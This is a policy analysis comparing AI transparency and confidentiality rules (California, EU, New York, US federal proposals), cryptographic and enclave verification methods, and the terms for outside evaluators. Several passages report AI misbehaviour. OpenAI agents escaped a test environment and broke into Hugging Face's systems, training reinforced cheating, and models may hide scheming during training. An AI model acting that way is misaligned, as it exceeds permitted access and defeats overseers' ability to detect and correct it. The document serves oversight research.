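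The Code's rules on reporting incidents also differ from California's. Signatories have two days to make a first report of a serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The theft of model weights counts as a serious breach even if no one is injured.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect any trade secrets, confidential business information and source code they obtain, along with public security and the integrity of investigations. The same duty applies to outside experts who help apply the Act. Officials may request only strictly necessary data, must secure it against attack, and must delete it when they no longer need it. The Commission can share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed an agreement guaranteeing adequate protection.

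### Requests for the EU's files

Despite Article 78's confidentiality rules, any EU citizen or resident can request documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies, under the EU's 2001 access-to-documents regulation. The Commission must refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies disclosure. If the Commission is unsure, it consults the company but makes the decision itself, and either the company or the requester can challenge that decision in court. If only part of a document qualifies for protection, the Commission must release the rest.

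FOIA's Exemption 4 has no such balancing test. In principle, a European journalist could argue that the public's interest in a dangerous test result outweighs the developer's interest in hiding it, but an American journalist could not. In practice, the European argument often fails early because EU courts have allowed the Commission to presume, without examining each document, that releasing files from some kinds of investigation would do harm. The AI Act does not settle whether the same presumption applies to model reports.

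A medicines case suggests that reports companies send to regulators in confidence might not stay confidential. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice upheld a decision by the European Medicines Agency to release a company's clinical study report. The agency did not have to presume that the report was confidential, and the company had not explained concretely how its release would cause commercial harm. Like a clinical study report, a report on a model's dangers is evidence a company submits about a product's safety, but it is more likely to contain information that could help someone misuse the product.

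The regulation has a separate exception for public security, and no public interest can override it. European officials who want to be certain of withholding a commercial secret therefore have a reason to describe its disclosure as a threat to security. FOIA gives American officials the opposite incentive, to describe a safety secret as a commercial one.

### New York's version

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million, California's maximum, for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

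The amended Act also creates an office for frontier AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which will publish annual reports. The department supervises banks and insurers, so it has long experience of holding companies' confidential files and questioning their contents. California gave the job to an agency that mainly handles disasters such as fires, floods and earthquakes.

### The federal reporting duty of 2023

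The federal government had its own reporting requirement for less than 15 months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological data. The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights, and the results of safety tests in which people deliberately tried to make the model misbehave. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

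The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President survey industries important to national defence. By the end of January 2024, Commerce had used the law to compel leading developers to hand over information, according to the White House. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports. It never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

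Companies could easily obtain strong confidentiality under this scheme. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing information if the company asks for confidential treatment, and it makes a breach a crime. Only the President can lift the protection, and only by finding that secrecy is contrary to the interest of national defence, so concerns about public health, consumer protection or democratic debate are not sufficient grounds.

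SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to decide which companies it covers, but it does not require them to report the compute figure. OES therefore has less information than Commerce did for determining whether a company should be filing.

### The federal bills of 2026

None of the federal proposals is law. The FRONTIER Act has the most developed history. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House in July 2026. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte's formal support, so the July terms may change.

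The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), borrows much of SB 53's language but closes some of its gaps. A developer that publishes a redacted document would have to send the unredacted version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who could also set standards for how developers justify redactions. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident, and would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was injured. But the bill would also let developers redact passages to protect their "risk-prevention mechanisms", a ground that California's law lacks and that might cover almost anything in a safety report.

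The July bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary would receive full audit reports. Large developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they followed their own safety frameworks, and they would have to publish the auditor's report. Two clauses give the Under Secretary only a redacted copy of that report, but the general clause on redactions requires developers to provide an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. Congress would need to settle which clause prevails, because an audit report with the failures redacted would be of little use to a regulator.

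Organisations licensed by the Under Secretary would also review the largest developers. They would send their findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, so the developer could not edit them first.

Under the July bill, state attorneys general could opt in to receive the confidential incident and risk reports, an idea carried over from a June draft. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) defends the idea by arguing that the federal government would no longer be a "single point of failure" in enforcement. But sharing the reports with states also creates more places from which a secret could leak. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the draft's audits and data sharing could put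 trade secrets at risk. The July bill partly addresses this concern for auditors by letting developers make them read documents on company premises and forbid notes or copies. It has no equally specific safeguards for the states, though the Under Secretary could write rules on secure transmission.

The July bill's reporting section requires officials to restrict access to those who need to know, but it does not exempt the filings from FOIA. Unless another provision exempts them, the Commerce Department would have to defend each refusal to release them under FOIA's ordinary exemptions, and it is unclear what counts as harm under Exemption 4. California's law avoids that dispute by expressly exempting confidential filings from public records requests.

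Two newer proposals would involve the government much more directly in overseeing models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are used, even internally. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

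Neither proposal's published description has much detail on confidentiality. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises incident reporting and "increased transparency" but does not mention trade secrets or who could see the evaluators' findings. Hashim and colleagues do not discuss confidentiality for the MONITOR Act either. Both bills will need detailed confidentiality terms, because an approval decision invites lawsuits and requests for the evidence behind it, and an official who works inside a company will learn things that were never in a filing.

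### How the regimes compare

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of an emerging consensus among US states and other countries that frontier developers should publish and follow safety frameworks. Governments agree much less about what regulators should see beyond the published version.

| | What developers must file | Who may see it | Can the regulator overrule a secrecy claim? | What reaches the public |
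|---|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force) | Short incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk | OES; for incident reports also the Attorney General, Legislature, Governor, state agencies and federal government | No express power; OES does not automatically get the unredacted text | Redacted frameworks and model reports; a yearly anonymised report on incidents |
| **EU, AI Act and Code** (in force) | Incident reports; full model reports from signatories; technical files and model access on demand | The Commission, national authorities, appointed experts, and some foreign regulators | Yes. Trade secrecy is no ground for refusing the Commission, which also rules on public requests, subject to the courts | A summary of training data; a list of systemic-risk models; summaries of model reports where needed to manage risk |
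| **US, FRONTIER Act, July text** (proposal) | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk; unredacted versions of published documents | Commerce officials with a need to know; state attorneys general who opt in | In part. It could set standards for justifying redactions, with no express power to order release | Redacted frameworks, model reports and audits; a yearly anonymised report to Congress |
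| **US, executive order of 2023** (revoked) | Training plans, security measures, test results, computing clusters | The federal government | Only the President, on grounds of national defence | Nothing by right |

A company can invoke secrecy to withhold information from the regulator or only from the public, and this difference matters more than any of the deadlines. The EU largely prevents companies from invoking it against the regulator. The FRONTIER Act would do the same, except possibly for audits, where its provisions are unclear. Neither makes developers publish more as a result. California in effect lets companies withhold information from both, because the state normally receives either a summary or the public version.

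It is hard to find a good commercial reason for California's choice, as long as officials keep the unredacted pages from rivals. Developers have a better argument on security, because every additional copy of a sensitive document could be stolen, and a state emergency agency may not be able to protect it as well as the company can. California might reasonably reply that it would ask for the unredacted text only when it doubted a redaction, but SB 53 does not explicitly give OES that option.

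The European arrangement has its own weakness, which is that it requires little public disclosure. Signatories to the Code need to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. Neither the Act nor the Code provides for an annual incident report like California's. European officials may know far more about a given model than Californian officials do, while the European public knows less than the Californian public.

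### Can the regulator keep the information safe, and understand it?

Regulators sometimes fail to protect the confidential information they hold. In 2017 the US Securities and Exchange Commission disclosed that hackers had broken into the system through which companies file their reports. The hackers read financial results before they were published. In January 2019 federal prosecutors indicted two men over the hack, and the commission sued a larger group over a scheme to trade on the stolen results. In January 2024 an intruder entered an online tool run by the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, where chemical plants had filed assessments of their own weak points. CISA found no evidence that the intruder had copied the data but warned the companies that it might have been copied.

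An AI regulator would hold comparable information from several rivals in one place, which would make it both useful and an attractive target. SB 53 requires OES to take "all necessary precautions" with internal-use reports, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same phrase. Article 78 offers better protection because it also limits what information officials can request and requires them to delete it. However, deletion could remove evidence that a developer had foreseen an incident, since an old risk assessment may look unimportant until the incident happens two years later.

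Regulators also need staff who can interpret the filings, which otherwise offer little protection. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one blueprint for federal oversight, warns that a requirement for review before release would bind only as far as the reviewing agency has the capacity to carry it out. That agency would be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The institute adds that government testing might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, since there are only about five frontier developers to cover. Even with so few developers, CAISI would have to keep up with every release.

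Critics of the FRONTIER Act raised the same issue in July, including in a post on the forum LessWrong titled *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July text partly supports the complaint. It provides for the Under Secretary's appointment in a line of its definitions, and the fees it would charge large developers are meant to cover the cost of registering them, with no mention of the much greater cost of reading their reports.

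Governments also have to compete with developers to hire from a small group of people. Of those who worked on *Trust but Verify*, Michael Chen has since joined OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has joined Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, has joined OpenAI. Three moves prove little, but a state office that must review every incident report will be competing with those companies for staff for years.

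Officials could reduce the security risk by reading the most sensitive material at the company. The FRONTIER Act would let developers require auditors to do the same. A hack of the regulator would then expose less information, but the regulator would have no copy to check if the company's account later changed. It would therefore need some way to prove which document its officials had read.

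## Checking a company's claims without taking its data

A regulator often needs an answer more than the data behind it. It may want to know whether a model can help with a dangerous task, how much computing power went into it, or whether the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. Several methods let a regulator answer such questions while the weights, training data and records stay with the company. Some need little more than a locked room, and others need special chips or recent cryptography.

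### Inspection and reading rooms

The simplest method is to send an inspector to the company to read records and question staff. The inspector leaves with findings but no files. In a supervised reading room, the company shows documents on a computer it controls and limits what visitors may copy. The FRONTIER Act would allow a strict version of this for auditors, in which developers could forbid them from taking notes.

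OpenAI received such a visit in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had used, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the inquiry was narrow. It covered seven questions agreed in advance, and the researchers could not query the main model involved. The agreed scope also left out how the behaviour arose in training, although OpenAI's own analysis found that training had reinforced complex cheating. (A later section covers the terms on which outsiders work inside companies.)

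A human reader can follow an unexpected lead, which none of the more technical methods can do. But the company chooses which records to show, and visits are slow to arrange. Beers and Toner (2025) found in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* that outside research on companies' AI systems typically required long legal agreements, a secure physical facility or tight limits on the questions researchers could ask.

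### Testing through a restricted interface

A regulator can also test a model from its own offices by sending prompts and receiving answers through a programming interface, much as a customer would. The weights stay on the company's servers. The EU's AI Office can already demand this kind of access. The company can also set the interface to return the probabilities the model assigned to different words, or the activity of its hidden layers, which are the stages of calculation between prompt and answer.

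Goyal and colleagues measured how much the wider access helps. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied what each could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. The results depended on the task:

- **Measuring unfairness between two groups.** More queries and a larger auditor helped more than access to the model's internals.
- **Catching a developer that passes off the model's response to one input as its response to another.** Access to the internals was decisive.
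- **Detecting lies by language models.** Access to one hidden layer made the crucial difference, and further layers added little.

The lie-detection test used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The other two tests used small classifiers built for the experiment, so their results may not carry over to frontier models. Those results still suggest that a regulator could sometimes accept more queries instead of deeper access, but not when it suspects the company of faking the answers.

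Testing a model through an interface also reveals the test questions to the company, which could train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Double Blind Evals* that even contracts and promises not to keep logs may not prevent such leaks. The company takes a risk too, because outsiders can use an interface to extract training data or copy a model's abilities.

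When the secret is a set of records, researchers can send their code to the data. The French video platform Dailymotion tried this in 2023 with the Christchurch Call, a coalition of governments, companies and civil society groups that works against extremist content online. Dailymotion put data about its recommendations on a secure server and gave outside researchers made-up data to develop their code with. It then reviewed the code and ran it on the real data. Without seeing the underlying records, the researchers learned that the platform's algorithms did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

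### Committing to a result in advance

Unlike these methods, a cryptographic commitment prevents a company from changing its account later. The company fixes a statement now without revealing it, as if in a sealed envelope. When it later reveals the statement, anyone can check that it matches the one it committed to.

The usual tool is a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and even a slightly different text gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, or to recover a text from its hash except by guessing the text.

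Suppose a model scores 62% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. The developer wants to keep the score private until release but be able to show afterwards that it did not alter the score. It publishes the hash of "62". After release it reveals the score, and anyone can hash "62" and compare the result with the published hash.

This version fails because the score is too easy to guess. A whole percentage has only 101 possible values, from 0 to 100, so a rival can hash all of them in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. The developer can prevent this by choosing a long random number, *r*, and hashing it together with the score:

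commitment = hash(*r*, score)

If *r* is 256 binary digits long, it has 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) possible values, too many for any rival to try. The developer keeps *r* secret until release and then publishes it with the score.

The commitment proves that the developer did not change the score after publishing the hash. It does not prove that the test was sound, that the developer ran it on the model it later sold, or even that it ran the test at all. A developer could commit to several scores and reveal only the most convenient, so a regulator should accept just one commitment for each test. A developer that regrets its score can refuse to reveal it, although everyone will see that it refused.

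Commitments would also help with inspections. An official who reads a document on company premises can take away its hash, and if the company later produces a different version, the hashes will not match. California already requires developers to keep the unredacted text of their published documents for five years. If they also filed a hash with the state on the day of publication, officials could later confirm that they had kept the original. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing, provided the company added a random number to any guessable text before hashing it.

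### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner should not be able to read. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed using enclaves to run safety benchmarks. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains that this hides the model from the regulator and the tests from the company, which protects trade secrets and makes the tests harder to game.

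In the design that Trask and colleagues describe, a test runs as follows:

1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a cloud provider's machine, and loads it with software that both parties accept.
2. The chip produces an attestation, which is a hash of the software, signed with a secret key that derives from numbers the manufacturer built into the chip. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.
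3. The company sends in the weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator sends in the test prompts and its own code, all in encrypted form. Either party may hide parts of its code from the other if a checking program confirms that those parts use only approved operations, none of which can send data out.
4. Both parties approve the run. The enclave carries it out and releases the result to whichever of them they chose beforehand.

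The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer to protect its keys and not to collude with the cloud provider. They must also trust the chip's lowest-level software, which is not public. Anyone can in principle rebuild the rest of the software from published source code and check that the hash matches. The chips are also vulnerable to physical attack, and according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), manufacturers have accepted less resistance to such attacks in exchange for speed. This weakness matters most when the company under examination owns the building where the computer is kept.

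Running a model in an enclave slows it only slightly. The survey reports a slowdown of less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion. Trask and colleagues put the slowdown at under 5%, but their figure comes from measurements that the chipmaker NVIDIA published in 2023.

Similar hardware might also help check training compute. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests adapting enclaves to verify how many arithmetic operations a chip has performed over a period. A regulator could then learn whether a training run crossed a legal threshold without learning what the company was training. This is still a proposal, and it would need a reliable way to add up the counts from many thousands of chips.

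### Two trials with real companies

The British government's AI Safety Institute tried an enclave with Anthropic in 2024, using software from OpenMined, a non-profit. Anthropic supplied a model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to run them on the model. Beers and Toner report that each side could approve or refuse every computation and that the evaluation took under two hours. But the model was GPT-2, released in 2019, and the questions were five rows of a public dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial did not protect any real secrets.

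Google DeepMind went further in the summer of 2026, letting two evaluators test Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model, inside an enclave. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), an American non-profit, took prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards from the unused reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content harmful in Singapore's context.

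According to OpenMined, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google did not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the responses from their own test, then gave Google a confidential report. No one published a safety score, so the public learned that the method could work but not how safe the model was.

Google DeepMind's announcement, by Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, says flatly that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report by Trask and colleagues, which the same three people co-wrote, gives reasons for more caution:

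- Google's code for running the model contained proprietary parts that the team could not replace in the time available. AVERI therefore could not confirm that all of the code lacked a way to send its prompts out, and it agreed to go ahead anyway.
- Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, so they could not fully check it against its published source.
- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

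Google owned the model, the cloud and the attestation service that verified the enclave, so AVERI's protection against Google depended partly on Google. That was acceptable for a pilot between willing partners, but a regulator that suspected a developer of cheating should insist on another company's cloud and an independent check of the attestation.

The test ran on a single graphics chip. The largest models would need encrypted connections between many chips, which the team has not yet tried. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review had replaced computing as the main burden. Standard contracts and software should make both easier.

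Testing in an enclave also does not establish whether the weights a company uploads are the ones its customers use. Beers and Toner hoped that later versions could stop companies from swapping an audited model for an unaudited one.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For an AI model, the statement might be "this answer came from the model I committed to in March". *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) sets out how an auditor could use such proofs on a bank's secret credit-risk model. Applied to a language model, the procedure looks like this:

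1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights, and the regulator fixes the test inputs.
2. The developer runs the model on those inputs.
3. The developer's software expresses the whole run as a huge set of equations that hold only if every step was correct, and generates a proof that they hold.
4. The regulator's software checks the proof against the commitment, the inputs and the output. It never receives the weights.

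The regulator does not have to check every equation. The software combines the equations into polynomials, which are expressions such as *x*² + 3*x*, and a false step changes the polynomial. Two different polynomials have the same value at very few points, so checking random points that the developer could not predict will almost certainly expose the error. Random masking hides the weights during the check.

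The regulator now has to trust only the mathematics and the programs that implement it, rather than a chipmaker or cloud provider. A bug in those programs could still lead the regulator to accept a false proof.

The main obstacle has been computing time. As recently as February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described this kind of check as thousands of times slower than running the model. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. Anthropic released FlashProve, described in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), and Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system that runs on one graphics chip. The table compares them with zkLLM, an earlier system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) tested. A token is a word or part of a word.

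| System | Model | Time to make the proof | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds for one run | 0.18 MB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 141 MB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses about 16 billion | About 9 seconds for 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch | 18.8 MB | Yes |

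A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model's own calculation and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times for FlashProve. No company would pay that for every reply, but a regulator could demand proofs for a random sample of replies after they had been sent. Proving one reply in 10,000 at 95 times the normal cost would add less than 1% to the company's computing bill.

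Such spot checks could close the gap that enclaves leave. If the regulator tested a model under one commitment and the live service could produce proofs under the same commitment, the company could not have used a different model for those replies. The checks would also catch the developer in Goyal and colleagues' experiment that passes off one response as another, without the auditor needing access to the model's internals. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

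The present systems fall short of that. Sable is not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of its proofs would reveal a model's weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public. FlashProve hides the weights, but Solberg notes that each proof checks only one token of the reply by default. An optional setting checks every token, but against a looser standard. FlashProve also accepts a reply that someone has cut short.

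Both systems produce proofs about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because ordinary AI arithmetic can give slightly different results from one run to the next. The company would have to serve that version to its customers, with some loss of quality. FlashProve's version produced a different next token from the standard model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

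Some methods need less computation because they check only part of a run. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the developer commits to a complete run and then proves only some randomly chosen layers. The method has worked on a model with 70 billion parameters, though in a single run. If a developer faked one layer out of 80 and had to prove eight, it would get caught one time in ten. Over 22 such checks, the chance of catching it at least once rises to about 90%. These odds may be enough to deter a company that serves millions of replies, but not to certify one crucial test.

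Researchers are also working on proofs of how a company trained a model, rather than how the model produced an answer. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) proposes a zero-knowledge proof of training for large language models.

### Evidence that calls for judgement

Enclaves and proofs can verify a computation only after someone has specified it, but much of the evidence about AI safety consists of messy records that people have to interpret. Even in the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff had to read the model's responses and decide which were harmful. A valid proof that a model passed a poor test is worth little, and its technical sophistication might make a regulator too confident.

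The records of a training run are a harder case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, wants outsiders to examine these records. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, Apollo expects that a model may show signs of scheming partway through training and then lose them, or learn to hide them, before anyone tests the finished version. An assessor would need to know what the staff saw at each stage and how they responded. Each correction might be reasonable by itself while the whole series taught the model to conceal its reasoning, and no one has a formula for detecting that.

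Defenders of the technical methods can reply that these methods reduce how much investigators must take on trust, even if they cannot remove the need for trust. In an inquiry like the one at OpenAI, the company's systems could commit to every transcript as they created it, so that investigators would know nobody had edited it afterwards. A program in an enclave could count how often the company's monitoring had raised an alarm across millions of transcripts. The investigators could then draw their own random sample to read, whereas without these methods they might have to accept the company's selection. Cofone and Strandburg propose a similar approach for decision-making algorithms. Companies would disclose error rates, which give away no trade secrets, and would have to explain any worrying pattern and perhaps disclose more.

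This reply is convincing about records that a company might alter or select, but less so about records that it leaves out. A commitment covers only what the company put into it, so no later proof can reveal a transcript that was never logged. Inspectors who can question staff and compare different sets of records are more likely to notice missing records.

The tools also do not oblige a company to use them. In the deployments that Beers and Toner studied, the company could refuse any question, and Beers and Toner suggest legislation for research that companies would rather decline. Their argument that companies can no longer treat privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse access was premature in 2025, because the evidence came from GPT-2 and some data about online videos. After the Gemini pilots, a developer would find it hard to justify refusing a confidential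 test of a small model's answers. It could still say, with some justification, that nobody has shown how to do the same for its largest models or its training records.

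## Outside evaluators and control over what they publish

A company that will not publish its internal records may still let an outsider read them. The outsider signs a contract, studies the confidential material and tells the public what it concluded. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access close to that of an employee. People then get the opinion of someone who has seen the evidence, but they cannot compare the opinion with the evidence. How much weight it deserves depends on the terms of the arrangement:

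- who selects the evaluator, and who pays
- how much the evaluator may see
- who may cut text from the report, or stop its publication
- what counts as a good reason for a cut
- whether the evaluator may tell readers about the cuts and how much they matter

An evaluator who has full access but needs the company's permission to publish may tell the public less than one who has little access but can publish freely. These terms are set by the evaluator's contract with the company, because the redaction rules in laws such as SB 53 cover the documents that developers themselves must publish, not outsiders' reports.

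### Who selects the evaluator, and who pays

Frontier AI companies currently select their own evaluators. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise in testing frontier models and independence, which rules out anyone who holds equity in the company. By mid-October Anthropic was working with METR, with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. It was also in early talks with Hugging Face. The criteria are sensible, but the company that sets them also decides who meets them and whom to invite back. Under European law, the Commission can avoid this problem by appointing its own experts to evaluate a model.

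METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, and the organisation is funded by donations. Companies do give it access and tokens, meaning free use of their models, for testing, research and engineering. This access may be worth more than a fee to an organisation that exists to study frontier models.

Personal ties are harder to avoid. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the existing safety groups are too close to the leading companies. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left for METR. Companies and safety officials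 reply that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at a frontier developer are well suited to judging its models. Both points are fair. A contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, would have fewer personal ties to the developers, but it would have a commercial reason to keep its clients happy.

In September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, published a letter setting out its own conditions for outside evaluation. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed it, along with dozens of others. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories want evaluators to have the same access to systems, data and workspaces as a company's own risk assessors, and to be able to reach the board, publish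 their results and work without fear of retaliation. They also want each company to admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view. That may be the most useful demand, because a company would find it harder to keep out every critic and readers could compare the evaluators' conclusions.

### Promises of editorial independence

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days, saying that assessors should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 13, 2026) reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern that findings might reveal trade secrets. The article relies on two unnamed people familiar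 with the talks.

The companies also feared that evaluators working in their offices would take proprietary information to rivals. Negotiators discussed letting company employees watch the embedded team at work and barring its members from working at another developer at the same time.

Both precautions have drawbacks. An engineer is less likely to admit doubts about a safeguard while another employee listens. A ban on serving two developers at once would strain a field with few qualified people, and could rule out comparisons such as METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered four companies in one month.

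The fear of leaks is still reasonable. METR sorts what it knows into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR disclosed two security incidents in August (METR, 2026). In March, attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, and it has since spent more on security.

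The case for letting companies control what evaluators publish depends on the concern that a report will itself reveal secrets. The risk that an evaluator will pass secrets to a rival does not justify such control, because the evaluator could do that without publishing anything. Companies can address that risk through confidentiality agreements, computer security and limits on who sees what.

That concern is difficult to meet because the same facts can matter to both rivals and safety. A person with knowledge of past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. For example, Anthropic says it cannot publicly share compute and training information because it is commercially sensitive. But when METR wanted to know why Anthropic's models were improving faster, one possible explanation was that the company was using more computing power to train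 them. Lorica reports that METR had to look at the compute figures to rule that out, and did so with confidence. Readers would need the same figures to check METR's reasoning.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its assessments. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, adds that the METR team has six members, that Anthropic has supplied them with hardware and office space, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

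A company without a veto over a report can still have the right to redact it. In the inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, as Goyal and colleagues note. This power is very broad because nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public. Removing facts makes the conclusions they support easier to dismiss, though companies could argue that redaction is compatible with editorial independence because it leaves the conclusions themselves alone.

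### Two METR reports on Anthropic

METR published two reports on Anthropic, in October and November 2026, under different terms and with very different results. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), considered whether Anthropic was right that its models posed little risk of catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. In the second, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

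| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR saw | Anthropic's internal risk report, and nothing else | Internal data, staff surveys and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks |
| What Anthropic could do | Veto publication, or redact any part | Redact any non-public information |
| What Anthropic cut | Nothing | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative |
| Reason given | None needed | To remove confidential information that could speed up other developers |
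| Effect, according to METR | Minor edits after Anthropic's comments, with no change to any conclusion | METR could publish its main conclusions, but not much of the support for them |

In its October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk. Anthropic could have stopped them from publishing these criticisms but did not, which counts in its favour.

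A company's veto over publication is a serious weakness even if the company never uses it. Readers don't see the reviews a company blocks, and an evaluator who knows about the veto may soften a draft without being asked. METR expected different terms for its later work.

METR's review was published without redactions, but the risk report it discussed was not. METR saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review also dealt only with the case Anthropic had made in writing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds that case from eight claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. A reviewer with only the report can find gaps in the reasoning, but will probably not find a fact that Anthropic left out of both versions.

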